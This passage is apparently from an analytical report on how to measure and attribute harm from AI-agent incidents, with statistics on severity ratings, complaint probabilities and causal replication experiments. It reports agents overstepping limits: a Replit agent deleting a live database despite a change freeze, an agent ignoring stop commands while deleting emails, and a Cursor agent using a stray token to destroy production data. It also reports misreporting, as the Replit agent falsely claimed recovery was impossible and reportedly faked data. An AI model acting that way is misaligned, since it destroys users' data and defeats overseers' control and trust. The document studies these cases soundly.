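Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or made the data public. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. Clayton's account matters for deciding who caused the harm, since a person made the change that opened the data. It matters less for severity, because the data would have been just as exposed if a colleague had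 given the same advice.

The rating could have been based on the exposure itself, which let unauthorised people open sensitive data for about two hours. It could also have been based on the potential harm if someone had copied the data, or on the response Meta needed, such as quickly finding the faulty permission and checking who had used it. It probably wasn't based on misuse of the data, because according to Meta there was none.

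A later case gives a little more evidence of how Meta assigns levels. In September 2026 an outside researcher reported a flaw in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, a private cloud computer holding their emails and files. Muse had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five levels. By potential harm alone, a flaw that could give outsiders access to people's emails looks at least as bad as two hours of excessive access for Meta's own staff, yet it got the lower rating.

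One explanation is that Meta gives more weight to data that is actually open than to data an attacker might reach. Another is that the March incident needed a faster response. Meta may also have changed the Muse rating later, since the rating is described with the word "initially". Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and the amount of data at risk in each is unknown.

The OECD's incident monitor classified the March event as realized harm. According to the AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, exposing sensitive data is itself a violation of rights, whether or not anyone misused the data. Meta denied that the data was mishandled, which is compatible with that position. A count of privacy breaches could reasonably include the event, but a count of people who suffered a known loss should not.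 The event would be labeled Sev 1 in either case, so the label can't be used to decide which count should include it.

A smaller event at Meta shows the opposite problem. In February, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the head of safety at Meta's AI division. Yue had clearly told it not to delete anything, and it ignored commands to stop. The agent itself caused a real person a loss, but no service failed and the damage was limited to one inbox. A severity scale built for outages would give the event a low level or none. A researcher who kept only incidents rated Sev 1 or worse would therefore exclude it despite its victim, while including the larger event, which has no known victim.

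### How bad it is and what response is wanted

Fred Hebert, an engineer at Honeycomb, attributes much of the confusion to using the same label in two ways. Descriptive severity is an estimate of how bad an incident is, and prescriptive severity is the response someone thinks it needs. Each level on a single scale has to express both, though they often differ. A bad software release that breaks the whole site may need one engineer to restore the previous version, while a security hole that has harmed nobody may occupy several teams for a week.

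Because the label triggers work, people have reasons to adjust it. In Honeycomb's examples, an engineer who expects to repair a widespread failure quickly may rate it low to avoid involving other departments that would slow the repair. Someone who sees a serious problem coming may rate it high to get help, even though no customer has noticed anything. Staff who deal with customers may argue for a high rating to show that the company takes a complaint seriously. Targets for the number of incidents discourage people both from declaring incidents and from giving them high ratings.

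Some companies deliberately accept ratings that are too high. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* tells staff who cannot decide between two levels to treat the incident as the worse one and discuss it afterwards. The reasoning is that calling in too many people does less harm than letting a serious failure grow. PagerDuty also allows riskier repairs for more severe incidents, so the rating affects both what engineers may do and how many respond. This policy is sensible in an emergency, but it raises initial ratings, so a count of severe incidents based on them will be too high unless someone later corrects the doubtful cases.

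Support teams do not always correct a wrong severity level. In GitLab's *Document criteria for potential exceptions to our definition of emergency*, an employee wrote that the support team rarely downgraded emergencies, even though many did not meet the written definition. Customers had an incentive to claim an emergency because the target for a first reply was 30 minutes at severity 1 and four hours at severity 2. The team may have had good reasons not to downgrade, such as a deadline that made a partial failure very serious for the customer. But anyone who counted these emergencies as cases of complete unavailability would have overestimated how often it occurred.

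Hebert doubts that stricter rules would help, because people use a label in whatever way gets the work done. Honeycomb therefore replaced its levels with six types:

- **Ambiguous**, the default, for something that looks bad but is not fully broken
- **Internal**, for tests and other events that do not affect customers
- **Security**, which has its own procedures and legal requirements
- **Time bomb**, for an internal problem that will get worse unless many people help
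- **Isolated**, for one or a few customers, or a limited part of the system
- **Major**, for definite damage to key features or important customers

The Meta incident would be classified as "security" under this scheme, and the scheduled deletion of a database as a "time bomb". Assigning a type can automatically bring in the right people. Labeling an incident "security", for instance, opens a private discussion channel and sends an invitation to the security team.

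After a year, Honeycomb was still using the types, and most of the engineers it polled had found them useful. This is one company's report on its own experiment, without a comparison group. Most incidents were labeled "ambiguous", and the software did not let anyone change the type once an incident had begun. Hebert finds this number of ambiguous cases acceptable, since responders often do not know what is wrong at first. It is a serious drawback for a statistician, who could not separate harmful incidents from harmless ones when most are labeled ambiguous, unless someone assigned a second type after the investigation.

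### Whether raters agree

For severity to work as a measurement, two people rating the same incident should usually give it the same level. A post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, proposes that three senior reliability engineers independently rate a company's last 50 incidents. If more than 20 percent of the ratings disagree by at least one level, the company gives its raters more training. The post reports no results from this test, and the 20 percent limit is more lenient than it seems.

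Suppose two engineers sort 100 incidents into "severe" and "minor". Both call 10 of them severe and 70 minor, and they disagree about the other 20, with each engineer calling 10 of those severe. They agree on 80 percent of the incidents. But each engineer called 80 percent of the incidents minor, so they would often have agreed by luck. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

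Chance agreement here is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These two engineers would pass a 20 percent test, even though they agreed on only 10 of the 30 incidents that at least one of them called severe. For scales with more levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between Sev 1 and Sev 4 more heavily than one between Sev 3 and Sev 4.

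Both engineers in the example found 20 severe incidents, so a harm rate calculated from either engineer's ratings would have the same numerator. Their disagreement about which incidents were severe would matter when comparing, for example, the severity of incidents caused by agents with that of incidents caused by people. If raters knew that an agent was involved and judged such cases more harshly, the comparison would be biased even if they agreed perfectly with one another.

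High agreement can hide other errors too. GitLab's support staff might all have agreed to leave a doubtful emergency at severity 1, which would give a high kappa for ratings that did not match the definition. Three engineers may also agree because they do the same job. Checkly warns that an engineer may see a minor issue where a colleague in customer support sees an urgent one. A better test would include raters from several departments and compare their answers with the written criteria. Precise criteria, such as "more than 25 percent of users affected", make agreement easier if raters know how many users an incident affected.

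### Why ranks cannot be averaged

Severity levels are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring the distances between them. Sev 1 is worse than Sev 2, but the numbers do not show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Averaging the levels treats every step as equal, which can make the less harmful of two sets of incidents look worse.

Suppose one agent causes a Sev 1 incident and three Sev 4 incidents in a year, while another causes four Sev 3 incidents. If users lose a million minutes of service in each Sev 1 incident, 10,000 in each Sev 3 and 100 in each Sev 4, they lose 1,000,300 minutes to the first agent, about 25 times the 40,000 they lose to the second. But the second agent looks worse by average severity, because its average is 3, the first agent's is 3.25, and lower numbers are more severe.

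The average also improves when staff report more small problems. If the first agent's owner starts recording minor failures and finds ten more at Sev 4, the average rises from 3.25 to about 3.8, although the agent is no safer. This can easily happen. *Learn from 50,000 incidents with the first Incident Benchmark Report*, from the incident software company FireHydrant, describes teams declaring more low-severity incidents because they wanted to learn from them. Counting the incidents at each level avoids this, because the ten new cases add only to the Sev 4 count.

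### Duration and other measures of size

*Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) found no statistical correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures, though two companies showed an extremely small effect. Duration seems more objective than a severity rank, and people tend to assume that longer incidents are worse. But one incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours because of an update to some logs and did not worry the staff much.

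The VOID contained almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations, but Nash ran a simulation on about 7,000 incidents from only nine or ten companies, and the correlation test appears to cover the same set. The severity ratings typically came from status pages, where companies rate their own failures in public. Each company may mean something different by "major", and small failures that never reached a status page are missing.

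A severity rating may also affect how long an incident lasts. If a severe rating brings 30 engineers instead of one, they may fix the incident faster, which would hide a tendency for severe problems to be harder to repair. The finding is therefore good evidence against using duration as a substitute for published severity ratings. It doesn't show that the length of an outage is unimportant to users, who lose more time with every extra minute.

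A more direct approach is to measure the size of the harm. One common unit is the lost user-minute, the number of people who could not use a service multiplied by the number of minutes. If an agent breaks a shop's checkout for 20 minutes and 30,000 people are trying to pay, they lose 600,000 user-minutes. If it breaks a page of spending charts for 13 hours and 200 people need it, they lose 156,000. Unlike ranks, these figures can be added and divided by exposure. But each unit leaves something out:

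| Measure | What it captures well | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost user-minutes | Loss of access to a service | Exposed or corrupted data; the greater value of some minutes |
| Failed requests | Errors in automated services | Wrong answers that arrive without an error; repeated attempts inflate the count |
| Money | Different kinds of loss in one unit | Losses without a price; lost sales are usually estimates |

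The Meta incident would score zero on the first two measures if every service kept working. A better measure for it would be the number of sensitive records that unauthorised employees could access, or the number that someone opened. Converting either count into minutes of lost service, or combining them in money terms, is possible in principle only after someone judges how much privacy is worth.

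Measures of size also have a statistical problem, because a few enormous incidents can dominate the average, as they can with recovery times. In a simulation, Nash divided real incidents into two halves and shortened every incident in one half. The average duration should have fallen, but in about a third of the runs it appeared to rise. A similar test in Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* used a 10 percent reduction. The result was clearer for a company with thousands of incidents, but still sometimes wrong.

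The same difficulty would apply to lost user-minutes if they are similarly uneven. A company whose agents cause ten incidents a year could cut the expected damage by 10 percent and still see its average rise. Publishing every loss, or at least the median and the largest, would be more informative than publishing only the average.

Nash prefers to study incidents in depth, but suggests that managers who want numbers count the people and teams who worked on each one. These counts are easy to collect, but they measure the effort of the response, which is closer to prescriptive than to descriptive severity. Nash's employer, Verica, wrote the VOID's 2022 report with sponsorship from Jeli, according to Silicon UK. Jeli sells software for analysing incidents, so the sponsorship is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, though it does not affect the simulation's arithmetic.

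### Severity levels as statistics

Severity levels are still useful for deciding how to respond to an incident, which is what engineers designed them for. Rootly argues that without a shared scale, every incident begins with a negotiation over whether it is bad and whom to disturb. A label replaces that discussion with instructions that everyone already knows. A rough rating is good enough, because responders can call in more people or send some home as they learn more. The negotiation does not always go away, however. The abstract of incident commander Em Ruppe's QCon San Francisco talk, *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?* (2026), includes a question to engineers about whether they still argue about severity during the incident itself.

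Severity labels can track harm over time only if raters apply them consistently from year to year. In August 2026, TechSpot reported figures from Meta's internal posts showing that major technical and security incidents had risen 40 percent in a year, while code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 percent. If both figures cover the same systems and period, major incidents per code change fell by about 56 percent (1.4 / 3.2 ≈ 0.44). But in one of the posts, from April, an employee warned that poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

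Trends in the number of major incidents depend on what engineers count as "major". Suppose a company had 100 major incidents in the first year and 400 just below that level. If the same incidents happened the next year, but worried engineers rated one in ten of the lesser ones a level higher, the number of major incidents would rise to 140. Engineers who had grown used to failures caused by agents could produce a fall by rating incidents a level lower.

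A company can check for this by having its current staff rate a set of old incidents again from descriptions that omit the original ratings. If staff rated 20 of the incidents major in 2026 and staff in 2027 rate 28 of them major, harsher ratings could account for all of a 40 percent rise in the official count. The descriptions need to include basic facts, such as how many people lost access, for how long, and whether any data was lost or exposed. An outside researcher could also use those facts to apply one set of criteria to incidents from Amazon and Meta, whatever severity level each company had assigned.

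## Who counts as an affected customer

Companies often describe the size of a failure by its customer impact. That measure depends on who counts as a customer, what counts as an effect, how long the effect must last, and how anyone would find out about it.

Suppose an AI agent at a payroll company pays 300 workers at one firm a day late. Twelve of them incur an overdraft fee, and four phone to complain. The payroll company has one affected customer, because only the firm pays for its service, even though the delay affected 300 workers. If the company ignores delays of less than two days, it can report no customer impact.

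Some people harmed by an agent have no connection to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In one incident, an agent was testing what a booking system would let it do when it removed another member from a waitlist. It could not restore the member's place. A count limited to the agent's users would leave that member out.

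Customers can also be affected in different ways, including lost service, wrong results, lost or exposed data, financial loss and distress. Three cases in which coding agents deleted live databases show how the number of affected customers changes with the definition. In all three, the owner eventually got the data back.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent's development work and the live app shared one database, so a command meant for development could destroy live data.

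The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data (Fortune, 2025). Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, according to the technology news site The Stack. The agent also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. Fast Company, in a passage reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, wrote that the incident was "not a catastrophic software failure", which better matches what SaaStr finally lost. An agent's own account of the damage is weak evidence, whether it suggests high or low severity. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the case and used a program to check the database instead.

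SaaStr temporarily lost months of collected data and called the experience "stressful". Lemkin had also run up $607 in extra usage charges in about a week, according to CPO Magazine, and Replit's chief executive promised a refund. Those charges covered the whole project, so they do not measure the cost of the deletion.

Replit had one affected customer, SaaStr, which was still building the app. None of these accounts describes an outside user who lost service. A count of people whose records the agent deleted would include the 1,206 executives, but they probably never noticed that SaaStr's copy of their details was missing.

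### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform uses a state file to track what already exists, but that file was on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of everything.

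While Claude Code was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it and ran a command to destroy everything the file listed, including the live course platform. This deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic backups disappeared too.

AWS had kept a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours later. Grigorev paid about 10 percent more for AWS to get faster support. Without that copy, the work from older courses would have been lost for good, though Grigorev was already planning how to rebuild the records of the course then in progress.

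The courses are free, so no paying students were affected. Students on the current course were working through its final modules and could not use the platform for most of a day. Grigorev did not say how many tried. The recovered database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers, but one student could account for many rows. If the average student had answered 60 questions, the table would represent about 32,000 students. More than 100,000 people have signed up, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, but many of them may never have submitted any work.

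### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

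*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes the morning after the data loss, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every later booking. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined within the previous 90 days were still paying, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

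Railway later found the missing data in its off-site disaster backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 message, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

How long the harm lasted depends on which effect one measures. The rental companies could use the software again by the time Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, but their recent data was missing until about April 27. Crane had expected the billing mismatch to take weeks to fix, though the recovery may have shortened that. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "a 30-hour outage" and "significant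 data loss". In Crane's post, however, 30 hours was how long PocketOS had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data. The data loss was temporary, and the AI Incident Database mentions both the disruption and the recovery.

Crane did not say how many customers PocketOS had. If 100 rental companies used it and each expected ten renters that Saturday, Railway could count one affected customer, PocketOS could count 100, and a researcher who included both the rental companies and their renters could count 1,100.

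Even the number of harmful events changes with the definition:

| What must have happened | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lost data permanently | No | No | No | 0 |
| The database owner's paying customers lost service | None reported | No, the courses are free | Yes | 1 |
| Anyone outside the owner's organisation lost service | None reported | Very likely | Yes | 2 |
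| The owner lost data for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

If these were the only candidates in a million agent sessions, the harm rate would be anywhere from zero to three per million.

### What the absence of complaints can show

Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the Cost Explorer interruption, implying that few customers had suffered. The strength of that inference depends on how many people the failure affected and how likely each was to complain.

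If a failure affects *n* customers and each independently complains with probability *p*, the probability that nobody complains is:

P(silence) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure affects 50 customers and each has a 1 percent chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance of complaining, it falls to about 1 in 70,000.

An absence of complaints should still change an investigator's estimate a little. Suppose the investigator initially thinks a failure is equally likely to have affected 50 customers or none. If each affected customer has a 1 percent chance of complaining, receiving no complaints lowers the probability that the failure affected 50 customers from 50 percent to about 38 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent. With a 1 percent chance, a failure would have to affect about 300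 customers before the probability of receiving no complaints fell below 5 percent.

If a failure would be obvious and harmful to many people who know where to report it, their silence is good evidence that it didn't happen. If PocketOS's customers had said nothing on that Saturday, it would have been reasonable to conclude that they still had their bookings. Silence about a spending chart is much weaker evidence that the chart works. The company also has to wait long enough for people to notice a failure, and check every place where they might complain.

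The formula assumes that customers complain independently of one another. Often they don't, because an error may be visible to all of them or to none. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody can see the error, and otherwise each of the 50 customers has a 2 percent chance of complaining. The average chance of a complaint from each customer is still 1 percent, but the chance that nobody complains rises from 60 to 68 percent.

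Records can also show a problem as solved when the customer has simply stopped replying. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's post, does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The customer wrote nothing more, and Railway's software automatically marked the thread "solved".

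### Errors that nobody notices

If the affected people cannot tell that anything went wrong, none of them will complain, whether the error affects five people or five million. A person who lost a place on the waitlist might assume that no place had come up. Someone wrongly refused a discount by an agent may take it for an ordinary refusal.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that in 152 of their 695 incidents, or 22 percent, nobody noticed an error until it had affected later steps or other people. In one, the agent of the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorised users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The incidents include only errors that someone eventually found, so the 22 percent does not measure the share of all agent errors that go unnoticed.

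Error logs help only if the software detects the error. Railway's *Incident Management* page says the company relies in some cases on customer feedback to identify problems, which would also miss errors that customers don't notice. Checking a random sample of the agent's work is better. If reviewers examine 300 of the 10,000 records an agent changed and find three mistakes, the best estimate is 100 mistakes in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 290. If they find none, there could still be about 100. This estimate does not depend on whether the affected people noticed the mistakes, but the reviewers must be able to recognise them.

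Errors also become harder to reverse the longer they go unnoticed. Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups*. Customers on Replit's Core plan can restore a live database to any point in the past seven days, according to *Data recovery*. If an agent changes a customer's address and nobody notices for four months, the correct address may no longer be in any of these backups.

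### Harm that someone repairs

Counting a deletion as harmless because the company restored everything would leave out the time without the data and the work of recovery. Crane told PC Gamer of being "up for two days straight" to get customers back online, and the customers were doing emergency work too. If 100 rental companies each spent six hours rebuilding their bookings, they would have spent 600 hours in total, even though Railway later recovered the data. PocketOS may also have had to merge the recovered database with bookings that customers had entered over the weekend.

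Reversed harm should therefore count, but only for what the customer actually lost. DataTalks.Club lost its platform for about a day and some of Grigorev's time and money. Recording the event in a database as a permanent loss of two and a half years of student work would be wrong.

Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on things the agent does not control. Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data from copies they had not known they could use. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own, but antjanlaban heard that an identical command had permanently destroyed the data. Nobody in that thread mentioned the disaster backups. Crane's story drew more than 50 million views, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. Publicity may have led Railway to look harder, but two cases are too few to establish that.

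Another customer accidentally erased data with a command inside the database and asked Railway for the same recovery. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone replied that the two situations were "very different" because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own systems. If that is right, Railway might have been able to help antjanlaban, who had also deleted a whole volume.

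### Data exposure without known misuse

Exposed data raises a similar problem, because the owner can close the gap but cannot undo access that has already occurred. The Meta incident, in which the company reported no misuse, was a privacy breach with no known loss to anyone.

The case for counting such breaches is that people give a company their data expecting that only certain others will be able to see it, and an open database violates that expectation even if nobody looks. The 18,697 records in the Lovable case measure exposure, not fraud or embarrassment, and some people may have had more than one record.

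A statement that there is "no evidence of misuse" has the same weakness as an absence of complaints. It is strong if the company logged every access to the data and found that nobody had opened it. Without such logs, it means very little, because fraud victims can seldom tell where the criminal got their details.

### Realized and potential harm

The best argument for counting only realized harm is that other people can check whether it happened, such as whether a customer lost a booking. Potential harm has no obvious limit, because any agent with permission to delete a database could do so, and someone who wants an alarming figure can always imagine a worse outcome. Wang, Zhu and colleagues excluded 52 of their 950 candidate cases because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm.

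Luck has a large effect on realized harm. Suppose a company's agents delete ten live databases in a year, and each time there is a 90 percent chance that a backup works. The chance that the company loses no data permanently is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A count of permanent losses would therefore be zero in about one year in three, despite the ten deletions.

That is also the main reason to count potential harm. The ten deletions are better evidence of next year's risk than the one or two permanent losses they might cause. But someone has to judge how bad each event could have been, and people with different interests will judge differently. A company can avoid most of that guesswork by counting only dangerous actions that an agent carried out or attempted, not those it merely had permission to take.

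It should also keep the two counts separate. If agents delete ten live databases and one cannot be recovered, the record should show ten deletions, one of which caused a permanent loss. Adding the two figures to get 11 harmful events would count the unrecoverable deletion twice.

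## When a harm is attributed to the agent

A log can show that an agent issued a delete command and that a database then disappeared. Attribution means deciding whether the agent, a person or something else caused the harm. People who agree on every line of the log can still disagree about attribution because they use "cause" differently.

### Three tests of cause

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. To test this, an investigator imagines the same events without that act. Without the agent's delete command, PocketOS's customers would have had their bookings on Saturday morning, so the command is a but-for cause. PocketOS's decision to create a token that could delete live data is also a but-for cause, because the command would have failed without it.

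Almost every harm has many but-for causes, including trivial ones such as the founding of the company. The but-for test also fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two agents send a delete command for the same table in the same second, either command alone would have deleted the table, so neither is a but-for cause.

A contributing factor is anything that made the harm more likely, larger or longer. For example, an alarm that sounds five hours late contributes to a six-hour outage, even though the service would have failed anyway. Amazon's staff listed generative AI as a contributing factor in the draft of their March briefing note.

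A root cause is the cause an investigator treats as fundamental, usually because fixing it would prevent a repeat. Investigators look for it by asking "why?" repeatedly and deciding where to stop. In the DataTalks.Club case, an investigator could stop at the agent's destroy command, at the old state file that listed the live platform, or at Grigorev's decision to copy that file over.

Many reliability engineers refuse to name a single root cause. Large services have several layers of protection, so a serious failure usually needs several things to go wrong together, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it. Naming one draws attention away from the rest, and investigators often stop at a person's mistake. These engineers prefer to list the contributing factors and consider a repair for each. The main argument for naming a root cause is that a manager can't tell from a list of nine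 factors which to fix first.

The choice of test for attributing a harm to an agent can change the harm rate several times over. Suppose a company has 100 outages in a year in which its agents make a million changes. Investigators find that an agent's action contributed to 30 of the outages, that 20 would not have happened without it, and that an agent was the root cause of five. The harm rate is then 30, 20 or five per million changes, depending on the test.

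### The "user error" argument

Amazon's defence of Kiro has the form of a short argument:

1. The engineer's role, or set of permissions, was too broad.
2. Any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage.
3. So the cause was user error, not AI.

Both sides accept that the permissions were too broad. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, so the broad permissions were a but-for cause. That rules out the agent as a cause only if an event can have just one. If Kiro had made the change without deleting the environment, the same permissions would have caused no harm that day.

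Amazon is right that any developer tool could have done the same, but this does not show what caused the December interruption. The agent could still be a cause, just as a faulty heater that starts a fire is a cause even if a candle could have started it. Amazon's point also does not show whether agents cause such events more often than people do.

| Claim | What it shows about the December event | What it shows about agents compared with people |
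|---|---|---|
| The role was too broad | The permissions were a but-for cause | Nothing, if people have equally broad roles |
| Any tool or person could have done the same | Nothing | People's rate is above zero |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | The agent's action was a but-for cause | Very little, because it is one case |
| People with the same role do this just as often | Nothing | Agents are no worse per change |

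The bottom row is the claim that Amazon would need to support with figures.

A better defence of Amazon is that a manager should compare the agent's work with an engineer's, because an engineer would usually make the change if the agent did not. If engineers with the same permissions delete live environments just as often, replacing the agent with an engineer would not reduce deletions, but narrowing the permissions would protect against deletions by either. Blaming the agent could then lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

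The best reply is that the safety of permissions depends on the judgement of whoever holds them. Companies give experienced engineers broad access partly because they trust them not to use all of it. The same access may be much more dangerous when given to an agent that treats a live environment as disposable. Agents can also make far more changes than people. At the same error rate per change, ten times as many changes would cause ten times as many failures.

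Quinn objects that Amazon treats AI as innovation when it works and blames people when it fails. If a company counts an agent's successful changes as the agent's work but assigns the failures to the engineer, the agent's recorded failure rate will be close to zero however often it fails. Quinn does not claim that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous, and admits to not knowing how good Amazon's are.

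Both sides can be partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents and engineers each make 10,000 changes with the same overly broad permissions. Agents delete six live environments and engineers delete two. The agents' actions were but-for causes of all six of their deletions, but engineers would probably have caused about two in the same number of changes. The share of the agents' deletions attributable to using agents instead of engineers is:

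(6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67%

Narrower permissions would have prevented all eight deletions, so the share due to the permissions is 100 percent. The share due to using agents is 67 percent. The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because some deletions required both the permissions and the use of agents. If the engineers had also deleted six environments, the agents' share would be zero and Amazon's defence would succeed on this comparison, although agents would still have carried out six deletions.

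### Testing the reported cause

Reporters and companies usually name a cause without testing it by experiment. ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, tests causes by rebuilding incidents, and has rebuilt the SaaStr deletion and many others. In the study, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compare each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's review or the victim's account.

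The agents confirmed 168 reports as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Even if all nine were false, they would make up only 3.6 percent of the total. But the search was for incidents involving agents, so it would have missed cases in which people blamed a colleague for an agent's mistake. And "confirmed" means only that a report matched the best public account, which often came from someone with an interest in the matter.

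Two AI models from different companies independently classified each incident, and their agreement was lowest on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm (kappa 0.65) and highest on who the attacker was, if there was one (0.88). When several root causes fitted, the labelling rule was to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule is sensible in a study of agents, but choosing the cause closest to the access settings would have produced different results from the same reports.

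One root cause in the study is "unchecked authority", meaning that an agent took a high-impact action without a confirmation or limit that a human process would require. ROGUE-AI treats missing safeguards of this kind as part of an agent incident, whereas Amazon gave them as a reason not to blame AI.

The researchers then selected incidents in which an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm, and wrote each report as a claim with five parts. An agent receives a task *T* in an environment *E* that contains a hazard *H*. It takes an action *a\**, which causes a harm *h*. In the SaaStr case:

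- *T* is to fix a broken search in a demo app.
- *E* is a code repository during a freeze on changes.
- *H* is a set of tests that uses the live database.
- *a\** is running those tests.
- *h* is the loss of the live records.

AI agents built two offline copies of each environment. One contained the hazard, and the other, called the control, was meant to differ only in lacking it. In the SaaStr control, the tests used a temporary database. Models then attempted the task in both copies, and a program checked the final state of the files or records to decide whether harm had occurred. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is:

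τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter adds the hazard, and the second is the probability when the experimenter leaves it out. The "do" matters because real companies with the hazard also differ from those without it in other ways. A company with careless permissions may also have poor backups and tired engineers, so comparing it with a careful company would mix these effects together. In the experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9 percent) and in one of 549 without it (0.2 percent), an estimated effect of about 17.7 percentage points.

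This difference measures the hazard's effect only if a model can reach the hazard, the harm cannot happen without it, and the copies are otherwise identical. Programs checked the first two conditions by running a deliberately reckless script in both copies, which had to cause harm only in the copy with the hazard. They checked the third by comparing the copies' files, tools and instructions. In seven of the 108 replications, no control passed this comparison, so part of the measured difference may come from something other than the hazard.

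### What the experiments found

The 108 replications covered 96 incidents. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it. The difference was statistically clear in 32 replications. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to establish a difference, 51 produced none, and two had no usable control.

The researchers also report that they reproduced the harm in 89 percent of replications. They counted a replication if even one session produced the harm, and they included later attempts on the 51 replications that had at first produced none. In those attempts, they used older or weaker models, allowed more steps or restored missing details of the product. The 89 percent is good evidence that most of the reported mistakes are possible, but the cause is well supported only in the 32 replications with a clear difference.

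As a check, another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original versions. Ten of its builds passed their tests, and harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions, close to the 11 of 33 in the original replications. But the two sets agreed on only six of the 11 incidents about whether the harm would recur. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

The experiments support part of Amazon's argument. Removing the hazard almost always prevented the harm, and differences between the incidents the researchers rebuilt explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2 percent for differences between models. A company choosing among these five models would probably prevent more harm by fixing its environment than by switching models.

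In at least two-thirds of the sessions that contained a hazard, the agent did no harm. In the SaaStr replication, the five models together wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did, even in 60 repeated sessions. The loss required both the shared database and the agent's decision.

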